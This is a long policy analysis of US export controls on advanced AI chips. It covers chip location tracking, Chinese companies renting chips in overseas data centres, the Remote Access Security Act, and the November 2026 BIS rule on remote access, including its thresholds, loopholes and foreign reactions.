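The Semiconductor Industry Association warns that a rushed mandate could undermine global trust in American chips. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have commercial reasons to verify where chips are, but argues that a government mandate would make American technology look more like a tool of the US government.

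Six companies that track sensitive shipments predict the opposite. They told congressional leaders in a letter that verification would bring faster approvals and larger sales, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026). Both forecasts come from parties with a financial interest, since the six companies could profit from selling the tracking and Nvidia would bear some of its cost.

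How customers respond to tracking depends largely on what they get in return. Commerce's first report would have to include any recommendations for loosening controls on countries that receive tracked chips. Buyers in Malaysia have generally needed a licence since 19 November 2026, so they might welcome tracking if it shortened the wait for one. If it didn't, they would have more reason to look for another supplier.

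### What the law would miss

Rehman supports the bill but considers it too weak because its audits are periodic and stronger mechanisms might not arrive until about four years after enactment. Both criticisms apply to the June amendment. Commerce could act before the deadlines and make every audit a surprise, but the amendment wouldn't require it to do either.

Smugglers can prepare for a predictable audit. Defendants in one case allegedly used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. In a March 2026 letter that Tom Cotton's office released, the bill's sponsors conceded that "no tool is foolproof."

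Even a strict rule would apply only to chips exported, re-exported or transferred after it took effect. It would not cover the GPUs Megaspeed has already imported unless their owner lawfully resold or re-exported them. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports a federal indictment alleging that Megaspeed facilitated diversion to China, so chips already abroad could matter a great deal. The amendment would let Commerce verify the location of these chips, but would not require it to. If the rule came in December 2027, another year of exports would also be exempt.

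Smugglers could also buy chips in the United States, as in the Hao Global case, and then export them illegally. The amendment imposes no requirements on chips inside the country, so these chips might not have any mechanism in place yet. Nvidia could close much of this gap by putting the same software on every chip it sells, including those sold to American customers.

Timed signals would not work on chips that owners never connect, but audits might still find them. The amendment would allow but not oblige Commerce to require a register of chips and a deadline for connecting them, which would expose unconnected chips sooner.

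Tracking would be least useful against lawful owners who keep their chips in place and rent them to Chinese companies. The Commerce Department's first study would have to consider chips that have been illegally "accessed", but the mandatory tracking mechanism would only have to detect diversion to a destination of concern.

### Judging the first year

BIS would learn more about whether mandatory tracking works from the chips that failed their checks than from a count of smuggling cases, provided it also inspected a random sample of the chips that passed. The count would be a poor test because better detection can raise the number of cases while smuggling falls.

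Suppose Commerce's tracking requirement covers a million newly exported chips in its first year, and 20,000 fail to confirm their location, though most might just have bad connections. Inspectors make unannounced visits to check a random 300 of the 20,000 and cannot find 60, or 20%. This implies that about 4,000 of the 20,000 are missing. The other 16,000 would be false alarms, which indicate how much trouble the system causes honest owners.

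The inspectors also pick 300 of the 980,000 chips that passed and find all 300. That result would rule out, with 95% confidence, a loss of more than about 1% of that group, or 9,800 chips. Allowing for sampling error in both groups, the total number missing could be anywhere from about 3,000 to nearly 15,000. Even the higher figure would be a small fraction of the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in 2024 and 2025. BIS would need a larger sample of the chips that passed to narrow the range.

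Prices in China would show whether smugglers had switched to routes the law does not cover. If tracking worked, smuggled chips from new, tracked shipments should become scarcer and more expensive relative to the same models in the United States. If prices barely moved, or sellers started offering more gaming cards and older servers, the law would have changed what smugglers sold more than how much computing power reached China.

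Commerce's first assessment of stronger mechanisms would be due about a year after the tracking requirement began, in time to use these figures. The assessment would have to examine costs, tampering and the likely gains in detection. The June amendment does not require Commerce to inspect a random sample or report how many chips passed, so Congress would have to ask for those numbers before the first year began.

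## Why renting chips abroad was legal, and how much computing it gave Chinese companies

A Chinese company that rents chips in a Malaysian data centre would trigger none of the checks in the Chip Security Act, because the chips stay where they are. Until 19 November 2026, such rentals usually broke no American export rule either. Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, told the news agency AFP that the controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it" (China Money Network, *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips*, 2026).

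### The opinions of 2009 and 2014

The gap goes back to October 2008, when a company asked BIS whether the export rules applied to cloud computing, in which customers run programs on someone else's computers over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that the rules did not apply to the service of providing computing capacity, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

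Two of BIS's other answers became important later. It decided that a provider is not the exporter of data that customers produce on its machines and then send abroad, and it told the company that it did not have to ask about customers' nationality. Training a model on rented chips produces a file of weights. By BIS's reasoning, the provider needed no licence when a customer in Shenzhen downloaded that file, and had no general duty to find out who the customer was.

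The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended this view in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) to software that customers use on a server without downloading it. The customer sends in data and gets processed data back, so BIS saw no export of the software. DeButts (2014), writing on a technology law blog, counted this as BIS's third opinion on cloud services and thought it completed the guidance on how providers could lawfully serve customers abroad.

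Each letter answered one company's question about ordinary business computing, years before anyone trained a large language model. BIS could have taken a different position on AI clusters, but it kept the old one. Even the November 2026 rule only narrows that position, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

### Bare chips, training services and finished models

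Companies sell computing over a network in several forms, and a rule written for one can easily miss the others.

| Service | What the customer sends | What the customer gets | What the provider normally knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare chips | Its own software, data and model | Trained weights, or answers for its own users | The contract, the number of chips and the hours |
| Managed training | Data and settings | Weights, or use of a model that stays with the provider | The above, plus the settings and size of the training run |
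| A finished model | Questions | Answers | The account and how heavily the customer uses it |

Limiting how many chips a provider assigns to each customer works best when customers rent bare chips. A managed training service may run many customers' jobs on one shared cluster, so an auditor would have to add up the computing each job used.

A rule that covered only training would miss Chinese companies that rent chips to run models they have already trained. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, was looking for European capacity in late 2026 mainly to run its models, though it also asked about training clusters.

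Neither kind of rule would stop a developer from training its own model on an American model's answers, a technique called distillation. The developer rents no chips to collect the answers and may need only an ordinary customer account. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to prevent distillation themselves.

### Partial restraints before November 2026

After BIS's 2009 letter, Americans still needed a licence for any service that they knew would directly assist missile programmes in certain countries, including China, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. "Knowing" included being aware of a high probability that the service would do so. BIS later extended the requirement to services for military-intelligence users. In May 2025 it warned that Americans might need a licence to help train AI models for Chinese companies if they knew the models would serve weapons programmes or military intelligence.

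These limits hardly affected commercial rentals. A provider that rented 5,000 chips to ByteDance for a video model would normally not know of any link to weapons, and the limits on Americans would not cover a Malaysian provider with no American staff.

BIS could also attach conditions to the chips themselves. In 2009 it had an exception that let companies export certain computers without individual licences, provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, even remotely. The condition still applied if a cloud company bought the computer, but BIS waived it where a cloud drew on many machines at once and nobody could tell which ones a customer had used. The reason for the waiver is much weaker for AI training, because developers usually reserve particular servers for weeks and the provider bills for them. In January 2026 BIS introduced a similar condition,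 which requires the disclosure of some remote users of licensed H200s.

In January 2024 the Biden administration's Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers, and foreign companies reselling their services, to verify the identity of every foreign customer and of the people who ultimately owned it. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers that trained large AI models capable of helping with cyberattacks. The government would have learned who was renting, but the rule alone would not have stopped a Chinese company from renting. It also would not have covered a British or Malaysian provider using its own servers.

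Commerce had not issued a final rule when Biden left office in January 2025. The duty to identify customers came from an order Trump signed at the end of his first term, while the duty to report AI training came from a Biden order that Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

A later proposal, the Cloud Security Act, would require less of providers. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in June 2026. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce (IANS, 2026, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*). A provider that earned most of its income from one Chinese customer would have little reason to report that customer.

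### The Remote Access Security Act

The Export Control Reform Act lets the government control exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, as well as Americans' support for certain weapons programmes and for foreign military and intelligence services. The Remote Access Security Act would also let it control remote access by foreigners. BIS could then require a licence for the rental itself, even if no chip crossed a border. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, says the bill covers US goods, software or technology, so it would apply to much more than AI chips.

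The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a bill printed in the Congressional Record, defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. The definition applies only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It includes access on a "negligent basis", which could expose careless providers to civil penalties, but the bill doesn't change the standard for criminal cases.

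Under the text before the House, Commerce could apply the bill to a customer from any foreign country. Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican and cosponsor, inaccurately told the House that it covered only users from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau.

Mike Lawler, the New York Republican who sponsored the bill, argued that a new law was needed because existing controls on physical exports do not apply to remote access. Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, added that Trump had withdrawn the AI Diffusion Rule without replacing its safeguards. Bill Huizenga said that those who cannot buy the chips should not be able to rent them either.

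BIS has since restricted much of the rental without the Act, by controlling the supply of chips to data centres. But a Chinese company can also rent a server in Oregon that was never exported, and the Act would give BIS much clearer power to restrict that.

The Act would not require BIS to use that power. Commerce would have to brief two congressional committees on any planned rule, including its likely effect on the economy, but would not need their approval. If Commerce were reluctant to upset a large chip sale, it could choose not to issue a rule.

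The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Remote Access Security Act by 51 votes to none. The full House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 to 22, with 39 members not voting, according to the roll call in the Congressional Record. The Senate received it the next day, and as of June the bill tracker CongressDocket's *Remote Access Security Act* page listed no later action. Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, had introduced a companion bill in December 2025, which went to the Banking Committee, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*.

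The bill was still pending in November, and Chinese companies feared that the scandal over Jensen Huang would give it momentum, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). In early December, press reports said the defence bill would restrict remote use under language McCormick backed. However, AIAIAI.FYI lists three chip acts in the text released on 8 December, and McCormick's bill is not among them. As of 9 December, it was unclear whether any of his language had survived.

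### Which companies rented, and where

American cloud companies were among the early suppliers. Osawa and Holmes found in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that Google and Microsoft offered Chinese customers Nvidia servers in data centres outside China.

By November 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asia, according to a *Financial Times* report. Summaries of the report differ on which chips they used. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) names the downgraded H20. Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers* mentions the H20 only to explain why training abroad had increased since April, when Washington restricted H20 sales to China. Techzine's version makes more sense, because companies renting outside China could get better chips than the H20.

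Under the headquarters rule, a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needed a licence to buy the chips, so these contracts had to leave ownership with someone else. Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs* explains that leasing was legal as long as a compliant third party owned and managed the hardware. The table shows some of the arrangements that later became public.

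| User | Location | Chips | Supplier or operator | Basis for the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Norway | More than 2,000 B200s | Nscale, a British company | Company filing |
| Tencent | Indonesia | 6,000 GB300s, planned | Nscale | Unnamed sources |
| Alibaba | Johor, Malaysia | Nvidia chips, number not given | Speedmatrix, in a YTL data centre | *New York Times* report |
| Moonshot | Thailand | High-end Nvidia chips, number not given | Not named | White House adviser Michael Kratsios |

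The Norwegian contract is the best documented. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) traced it to Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore that supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for an American stock market listing did not directly mention ByteDance, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. An investor or export official could have read the filings without realising that a Chinese company was using the chips.

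Nscale's other Chinese business is less certain. The *Financial Times* put its leases with Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Tencent, at about $3 billion, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026).

Southeast Asia has far more capacity of this kind. *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the *New York Times* looked at 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand and linked at least 29 to companies with partial Chinese ownership or Chinese customers. American banks, hedge funds and public pension managers had put nearly $7.5 billion into companies behind such centres by the end of September 2026. The number of centres shows how widespread the business was, but not how much computing it supplied, because a centre with one small Chinese customer counts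 the same as one that serves only ByteDance.

Demand rose further as new restrictions approached. In November 2026 one major Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to lock in foreign capacity, and other companies had contacted data centres about reservations, according to *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (Reuters, in The Business Times, 2026). Moonshot was reportedly looking for Nvidia chip capacity in Europe at the same time. American law did not then restrict cloud companies from selling it computing, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026).

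### How much computing this adds up to

The US government does not seem to have known how much computing Chinese companies rented abroad. In August 2026 it was still working out which companies rented chips there, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The contracts with published chip numbers are small. ByteDance's chips in Norway and Tencent's in Indonesia total about 8,000, while Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 466,000 to China in 2024 and 2025.

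Contract values suggest that Chinese companies rented a larger amount of computing. A B300, a recent Nvidia chip, rented for $7.19 an hour in late November. At that price, Nscale's $3 billion in contracts with Chinese customers would pay for about 48,000 chips for one year, or 9,500 for five. Long contracts usually cost less per hour, so these customers may be getting more chips than that.

Oracle's reported $7 billion deal with Tencent could be larger than all of these. Cancelling it would reportedly have stopped a shipment of 100,000 advanced chips. If all of them were for Tencent, they would equal more than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for two years of smuggling.

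King (2026) estimated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that China would own less than 5% as much computing power as the United States in 2026, and calculated that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could add more than 60% to China's total. For example, if the United States has 100 units of computing and China has 5, renting 3 units increases China's supply by 60%. This is a hypothetical scenario, since King calls the amount that Chinese companies actually rent unknown.

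There is also no firm figure for the share of Chinese AI training done on rented chips. Companies use some of the rented capacity to answer users' questions instead of training models, and they seldom publish the split.

The AI developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If release dates depended only on computing power, this would mean Moonshot gets at least half of its computing power from abroad. But staff, data and research problems also affect the schedule, so the actual share could be quite different.

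### Should the United States allow monitored rental?

The best argument for allowing rental is that a Chinese company gets less from renting chips than from buying them. If Alibaba buys 10,000 chips and installs them near Beijing, it can use them for years, for any purpose, and Washington cannot take them back, but a provider renting it the same chips in Johor can end the contract. The Chinese military would also have good reason to keep secret work off a foreign company's servers.

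Cloud providers already know how many chips each customer reserves and for how long. A customer that runs thousands of closely linked chips near full power for weeks is probably training an AI model. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that if the government regulated cloud access, providers could also compare a customer's declared use with its line of business.

Suppliers can limit access too. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia was requiring its partners to meet a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. That would still let Chinese companies take almost half.

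Renting out chips also earns money for Nvidia and its partners. At $7.19 an hour each, 10,000 B300s bring in about $630 million a year if they are always in use. According to Morales, ByteDance's contract helped Nscale win later deals with Microsoft and Anthropic, so Chinese money indirectly helped build capacity for American companies. A ban also gives Beijing another reason to develop its own chips, experts told AFP (Deccan Chronicle, *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs*, 2026).

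Critics can answer that the trained model matters more than the chips and does not stay abroad with them. A model with 3 trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about 3 terabytes, which a customer could download in 40 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Developers also save copies during training, so a provider that cut off access halfway through would prevent further training but leave the customer with most of the work done so far.

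Civilian and military users are also hard to separate. According to Faisal, Alibaba uses the Southeast Asian data centres and helped to set up an AI laboratory with ties to China's military. Researchers at the laboratory have looked for ways to automate cyberattacks. This does not show that anyone used the rented chips for military work, but a provider that saw only an Alibaba contract would have had little chance of finding out.

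Providers are also poor monitors of their best customers because they depend on the revenue. Nscale would have lost almost three-quarters of its 2025 revenue if it had turned away ByteDance's subsidiary. BIS has even less reason to rely on reports from a data centre whose owner is partly Chinese.

The revenue argument depends on whether other customers would rent the same chips. Stan (2026) reports in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* that Asian data centres began offering their capacity to American buyers after the November rule. B300 rental prices had fallen by 7% since the end of October. If that drop reflects the loss of Chinese customers, providers could replace much of the income, though one month of prices is too little data to be sure.

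Monitored rental is therefore easier to defend than the system before November 2026, under which most providers had no duty to identify a customer's parent company, report large training runs or keep records for BIS. With those duties in place, BIS could at least see which Chinese companies were training large models and stop them from renting more chips. It would still have to decide how capable a model to let them take back to China.

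## The November 2026 rule on remote access, step by step

Since 19 November 2026, a company has needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will give Chinese companies a large amount of computing power. The rule does not restrict the rental of that computing power.

The requirement is in a new section of the regulations, 744.24. The rule refers to "advanced SI semiconductors", where SI stands for "super intelligence". The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in a footnote that an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new term does not change which chips need a licence, and the rule is not limited to AI systems that outperform people.

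### What triggers the requirement

Section 744.24 covers the chips in category 3A090, the computers in 4A090, the related ".z" products, and associated software and technology. According to Morrison Foerster, it excludes high-bandwidth memory, which has its own entry in 3A090. It apparently also excludes the H20, which falls below the category's thresholds.

The requirement still applies when the chips are built into a foreign-made server. American export rules normally exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American content, but section 744.24 allows no such exemption when the supplier knows of the restricted use.

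The rule applies only if the supplier has "knowledge" of that use at the time of the transaction. As in BIS's older controls, being aware of a high probability of that use counts as knowledge. A server maker whose customer mentions a large contract with ByteDance therefore has knowledge. Suppliers must also check who owns their customers, so they cannot safely avoid asking.

A customer counts if it or its ultimate parent is based in Macau or a D:5 country, as under the headquarters rule. Spring, the ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore that rents chips in Norway, therefore counts. So does a Chinese company that gets its computing indirectly, for example through a Singapore cloud reseller.

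Renting to a Singapore company with a Chinese minority shareholder apparently does not trigger section 744.24 if the company's headquarters and ultimate parent are both in Singapore, even though the data centre has to look for Chinese ownership.

### How much computing the threshold allows

The requirement applies only if the data centre provides these customers with more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", the combined TPP of the chips they can use. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, so the threshold is equivalent to:

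12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

For chips with a TPP of 36,000, which is roughly that of Nvidia's B200, the number is about 333.

| Chip | TPP | Chips at the threshold | Eight-chip servers that stay below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | About 2,404 | 300 |
| H100 | About 15,832 | About 758 | 94 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | About 333 | 41 |

ByteDance's 2,000 or more B200s in Norway total at least 72 million TPP, six times the threshold. A cluster of 512 H100s totals about 8 million, so a Chinese company can still rent one without triggering section 744.24.

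To see what a customer could do with chips at the threshold, divide the TPP by 16. This gives their peak speed in 16-bit operations, which developers often use for training:

12,000,000 / 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations per second

Training runs rarely reach peak speed. At 40% of it, the chips would perform this many operations in a 30-day month of about 2.6 million seconds:

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 8 × 10^23

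DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is a convenient comparison because the company published its training details. The model uses 37 billion parameters to process each token (a word or part of a word), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations in total. A customer at the threshold could perform that many operations in a little over four months.

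The largest models need far more computing. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Training it at the threshold would take more than 50 years. Few developers publish such figures for their 2026 models, but the leading models probably used at least as much. The threshold therefore stops a Chinese company from training a frontier model at one site without a licence, but leaves it enough computing to train smaller models, adapt existing ones and run experiments.

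The threshold is much looser for running a finished model. Producing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 74 billion for V3. Even at 10% of peak speed, chips at the threshold could produce about a million tokens a second, enough for almost 90 million 1,000-token answers a day. BIS says it wants to restrict computing used for "training or running" advanced models, but a company could serve a great many users without needing a licence.

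It is less clear how BIS will count several small customers. Suppose a data centre rents 100 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies. None comes near the threshold, but together they have almost 16 million TPP. BIS's introduction to the rule refers in one place to computing for "an entity" and in another to "companies". Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing that serves these customers from the rest, which suggests the firm expects BIS to count the customers together.

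### Linked sites and changes of use

Section 744.24 counts "linked data centers" together toward the threshold, meaning those networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. Suppose an operator rents Tencent 500 H100s in Johor and another 500 in Kuala Lumpur. Each site has about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is 15.8 million and the requirement applies.

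The requirement also covers changes of use after the chips arrive. A data centre that bought chips to serve a local bank would need a licence before renting 1,000 H100s to Alibaba. So would a later owner that had no part in the original purchase. Without this provision, an operator could buy chips for an unrestricted customer and switch to a Chinese one a month later.

A change of customer is much harder for BIS to notice than a shipment, because no chips move. BIS would have to learn of it from a licence application, an audit, an informant or the operator's own records.

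### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement in section 744.24 does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as the software online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) adds that the customer must use the computing only for this purpose and that reporting requirements apply.

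The exemption is valuable to ByteDance, which recommends videos to a very large number of people. But ByteDance also develops large AI models, and it can use the same chips for both. A data centre operator that rents out bare chips normally cannot see what customers compute on them, so ByteDance could train a language model when demand for recommendations was low. That would break the exclusive-use condition, but the operator would need technical monitoring as well as a contractual promise to have a good chance of detecting it.

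### Review and the 90-day deadline

BIS reviews licence applications under section 744.24 case by case, which is more lenient than its policy on purchases. It would presume denial if Alibaba applied to buy B200s for its own data centre in Norway, but would weigh the application on its merits if a Norwegian company applied to buy the same chips and rent them to Alibaba. BIS nonetheless calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls".

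Data centres that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Applying by that date is not enough. Licences took an average of 62 days in 2025, so an operator that applied in January 2027 could easily miss the deadline.

An operator that continues a rental without a licence will "face future export restrictions". BIS may have chosen this penalty because an uninterrupted rental involves no new export or transfer that the agency could license. The threat is serious for a company that plans to expand, but weaker for one that already has all the chips it needs.

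Morrison Foerster also describes a separate 30-day allowance for certain shipments that were already on their way when the rule took effect.

### The licence requirement for five countries

A separate licence requirement covers chips shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferred within any of those countries, no matter who will use them. This requirement has no 12 million threshold, so even a single H100 server can need a licence. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

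Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the exemption for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States depends on monthly reports. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a licence under this requirement, while a Malaysian competitor would need one. The exemption does not extend to section 744.24, so Microsoft's supplier would still need a licence if Microsoft planned to rent 2,000 of those H100s to Alibaba.

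BIS says the five countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS gives no country-by-country evidence and does not show what new licences would achieve compared with better enforcement of existing rules.

Public evidence is strongest for Singapore and Malaysia, where the companies in several large smuggling cases operated. BIS has also blacklisted companies in Thailand over the risk of diversion. The best-known Indonesian example, Tencent's planned use of 6,000 chips, is a rental, not smuggling. It is harder to tell from the public cases why BIS included Brazil. BIS may have intelligence it cannot publish, but outsiders cannot check whether it chose the right five countries.

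BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. It may respond by restricting imports, adding licence requirements, lowering a country's status in the export control system, or blacklisting the people and companies involved. Import restrictions would affect industries unrelated to chips, which gives governments a reason to cooperate even if their own data-centre companies object.

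For advanced logic chips from designers in countries that need a licence, the rule also narrows the ways that foundries and packaging companies can overcome the presumption that such a chip belongs in 3A090.a. It formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the category for model weights, but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

### Four test cases

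Suppose Alibaba wants to rent 2,000 H100s, which have a combined TPP of almost 32 million. Whether section 744.24 applies depends on how Alibaba arranges the rental.

| Arrangement | Does section 744.24 apply? |
|---|---|
| All the chips are at one Malaysian data centre | Yes |
| Three unlinked sites each hold a third of them | Apparently not, but the meaning of "linked" is uncertain |
| Alibaba rents through a company that hides its ownership | Yes, if the supplier has "knowledge" |
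| The chips are in the United States and were never exported | Apparently not |

The licence requirement for a Malaysian data centre serving Alibaba depends on whether the operator already has the chips and who is renting them. If the operator needs new chips, its supplier needs a licence because of both where the chips are going and who will use them. If the operator already has the chips but is renting them to someone else, it needs a licence before switching to Alibaba. If it was already serving Alibaba before the rule came out, it needs a licence by 17 February 2027.

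The rule is weakest against an existing operator that wants no more chips. Such an operator would need to replace only about nine of its 2,000 H100s each year, so it could keep serving Alibaba for a long time with a few spares. BIS could still add the operator to the Entity List.

Each of three unlinked sites would have about 667 H100s, or 10.6 million TPP, which is below the threshold. BIS would still review new chips for Malaysia under the country requirement. An operator in a country without such a requirement could apparently buy them without a licence.

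The uncertainty is greatest when the customer links the sites itself. For example, Alibaba could rent from three unrelated landlords that each provide only chips and an internet connection, then use its own software to divide a training run among them. It is unclear whether that would make the sites "linked", and each landlord might not know about the other two. The export regulations separately forbid deliberate evasion, but BIS would have to prove that someone had split the contract for that purpose. Alibaba would not need to link the sites to run copies of a finished model at all three.

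**Hidden ownership.** Alibaba might rent chips through a Singapore company that lists a local lawyer as its owner. The rule is meant to restrict this kind of arrangement because the customer's real parent is Chinese. Whether the chip supplier broke the rule depends on what it knew. If the Singapore company was six months old and would not explain why it needed 2,000 H100s, a supplier that ignored these signs could be liable. A supplier that was careful but was fooled by forged documents would have a much better defence.

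A Chinese start-up might move to Singapore by registering a parent company and appointing a chief executive there, while most of its engineers stay in Beijing. BIS would have to decide where its headquarters really was, and a data centre operator would have to predict BIS's decision before signing a contract.

**Chips that never left the United States.** If the 2,000 H100s are in Oregon, nobody has exported them, and an in-country transfer can happen only within a foreign country. BIS's introduction refers to data centres "wherever located", but the licence requirement applies only to an export, re-export or transfer. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS's older position on remote use of software covered American servers too.

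An arrangement that combines chips in the United States with chips abroad is harder to judge. An American provider might rent Alibaba 400 H100s in Oregon and another 400 at a linked site in Dublin, for a total of 12.7 million TPP. The Oregon chips would need no export licence, but they might raise the total enough that the chips bound for Dublin would need one.

### The dispute over earlier rentals

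The rule also includes claims about whether earlier rentals were legal. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". Many data centres had relied on BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014.

BIS says in its introduction that a licence is already required to export advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in China. The headquarters rule was generally understood to cover only chips that a Chinese company would receive, but "for" could also include chips that a Malaysian operator bought specifically to rent to ByteDance and kept. On that broader reading, some of the existing rentals would have involved unlicensed exports from the start.

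Under the older opinions, providing computing is not an export, which supports the narrow reading for the rental itself. The opinions give that reading less support for the earlier shipment of chips to the data centre, which was an export whatever the operator did with them afterwards. Even before November 2026, the plan to serve a Chinese customer may have meant that the shipment needed a licence. If so, BIS would not have needed a new end-use control to cover the clearest cases, though it might still have wanted one to remove doubt and set a threshold.

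In its May 2026 guidance, BIS let data centres keep using chips that may have needed a licence, but it did not forgive past violations.

Operators that want to meet the 90-day deadline face a dilemma. To get a licence, an operator has to tell BIS that it has been providing a large amount of computing to a Chinese company. If BIS takes the broad view of the old rules, the application could become evidence of an earlier violation. An operator that doesn't apply avoids this risk but may lose access to new chips. BIS could encourage applications by promising not to penalise operators that reasonably relied on its earlier opinions.

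### Malaysia's response

Malaysia's government accepted part of the rule but questioned how it would work. On 18 November, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said Malaysian data centres should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia had attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021.

Johari also wanted Washington to explain the licensing requirements and the treatment of data centres that provide services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). The second point matters especially to operators that rent to cloud companies and may not know who the final users are. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government planned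 to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it had official word from Washington. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports a call for more guidance and support for companies.

By 1 December, Johari was telling parliament Malaysia could not enforce the American rules without better records of who was buying the chips. He asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). BIS should get much of this information from the new licence applications and monthly reports. If BIS shared it, Malaysian customs officers could compare the approved buyers with actual imports and later exports, though BIS would have to protect companies' commercial secrets.

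*Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from other countries. His position conflicts with the rule, which exempts American companies from the country requirement and applies it to everyone else. Anwar cannot remove an American supplier's duty to get a licence, but his objection could make the rule harder to enforce because BIS needs Malaysian cooperation to inspect data centres and trace chips.

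### Investors, China and other critics

Investors reacted quickly to the rule. EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) reports that shares in MN Holdings fell as much as 19% during trading on 17 November. A week later, Mustaffa (2026), in *Sudden chill amid a boom*, wrote that investors and lenders were reassessing Malaysian projects that depended on Chinese demand. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand’s 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline* (2026) warned that the limits on serving Chinese companies might also hurt Thailand's data centre expansion.

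Nvidia has promised to apply the rule worldwide, but its 51% quota for non-Chinese customers does not ensure compliance. A partner with 2,000 H100s could rent 980 of them to Chinese companies and still meet the quota. Those 980 chips would total about 15.5 million TPP, which exceeds the rule's threshold.

China's Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures on 17 November, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman said China would "do what is necessary" to protect its rights. China has less direct control over these rentals than over H200 imports, because the chips and most of the operators are in other countries, but it could retaliate elsewhere.

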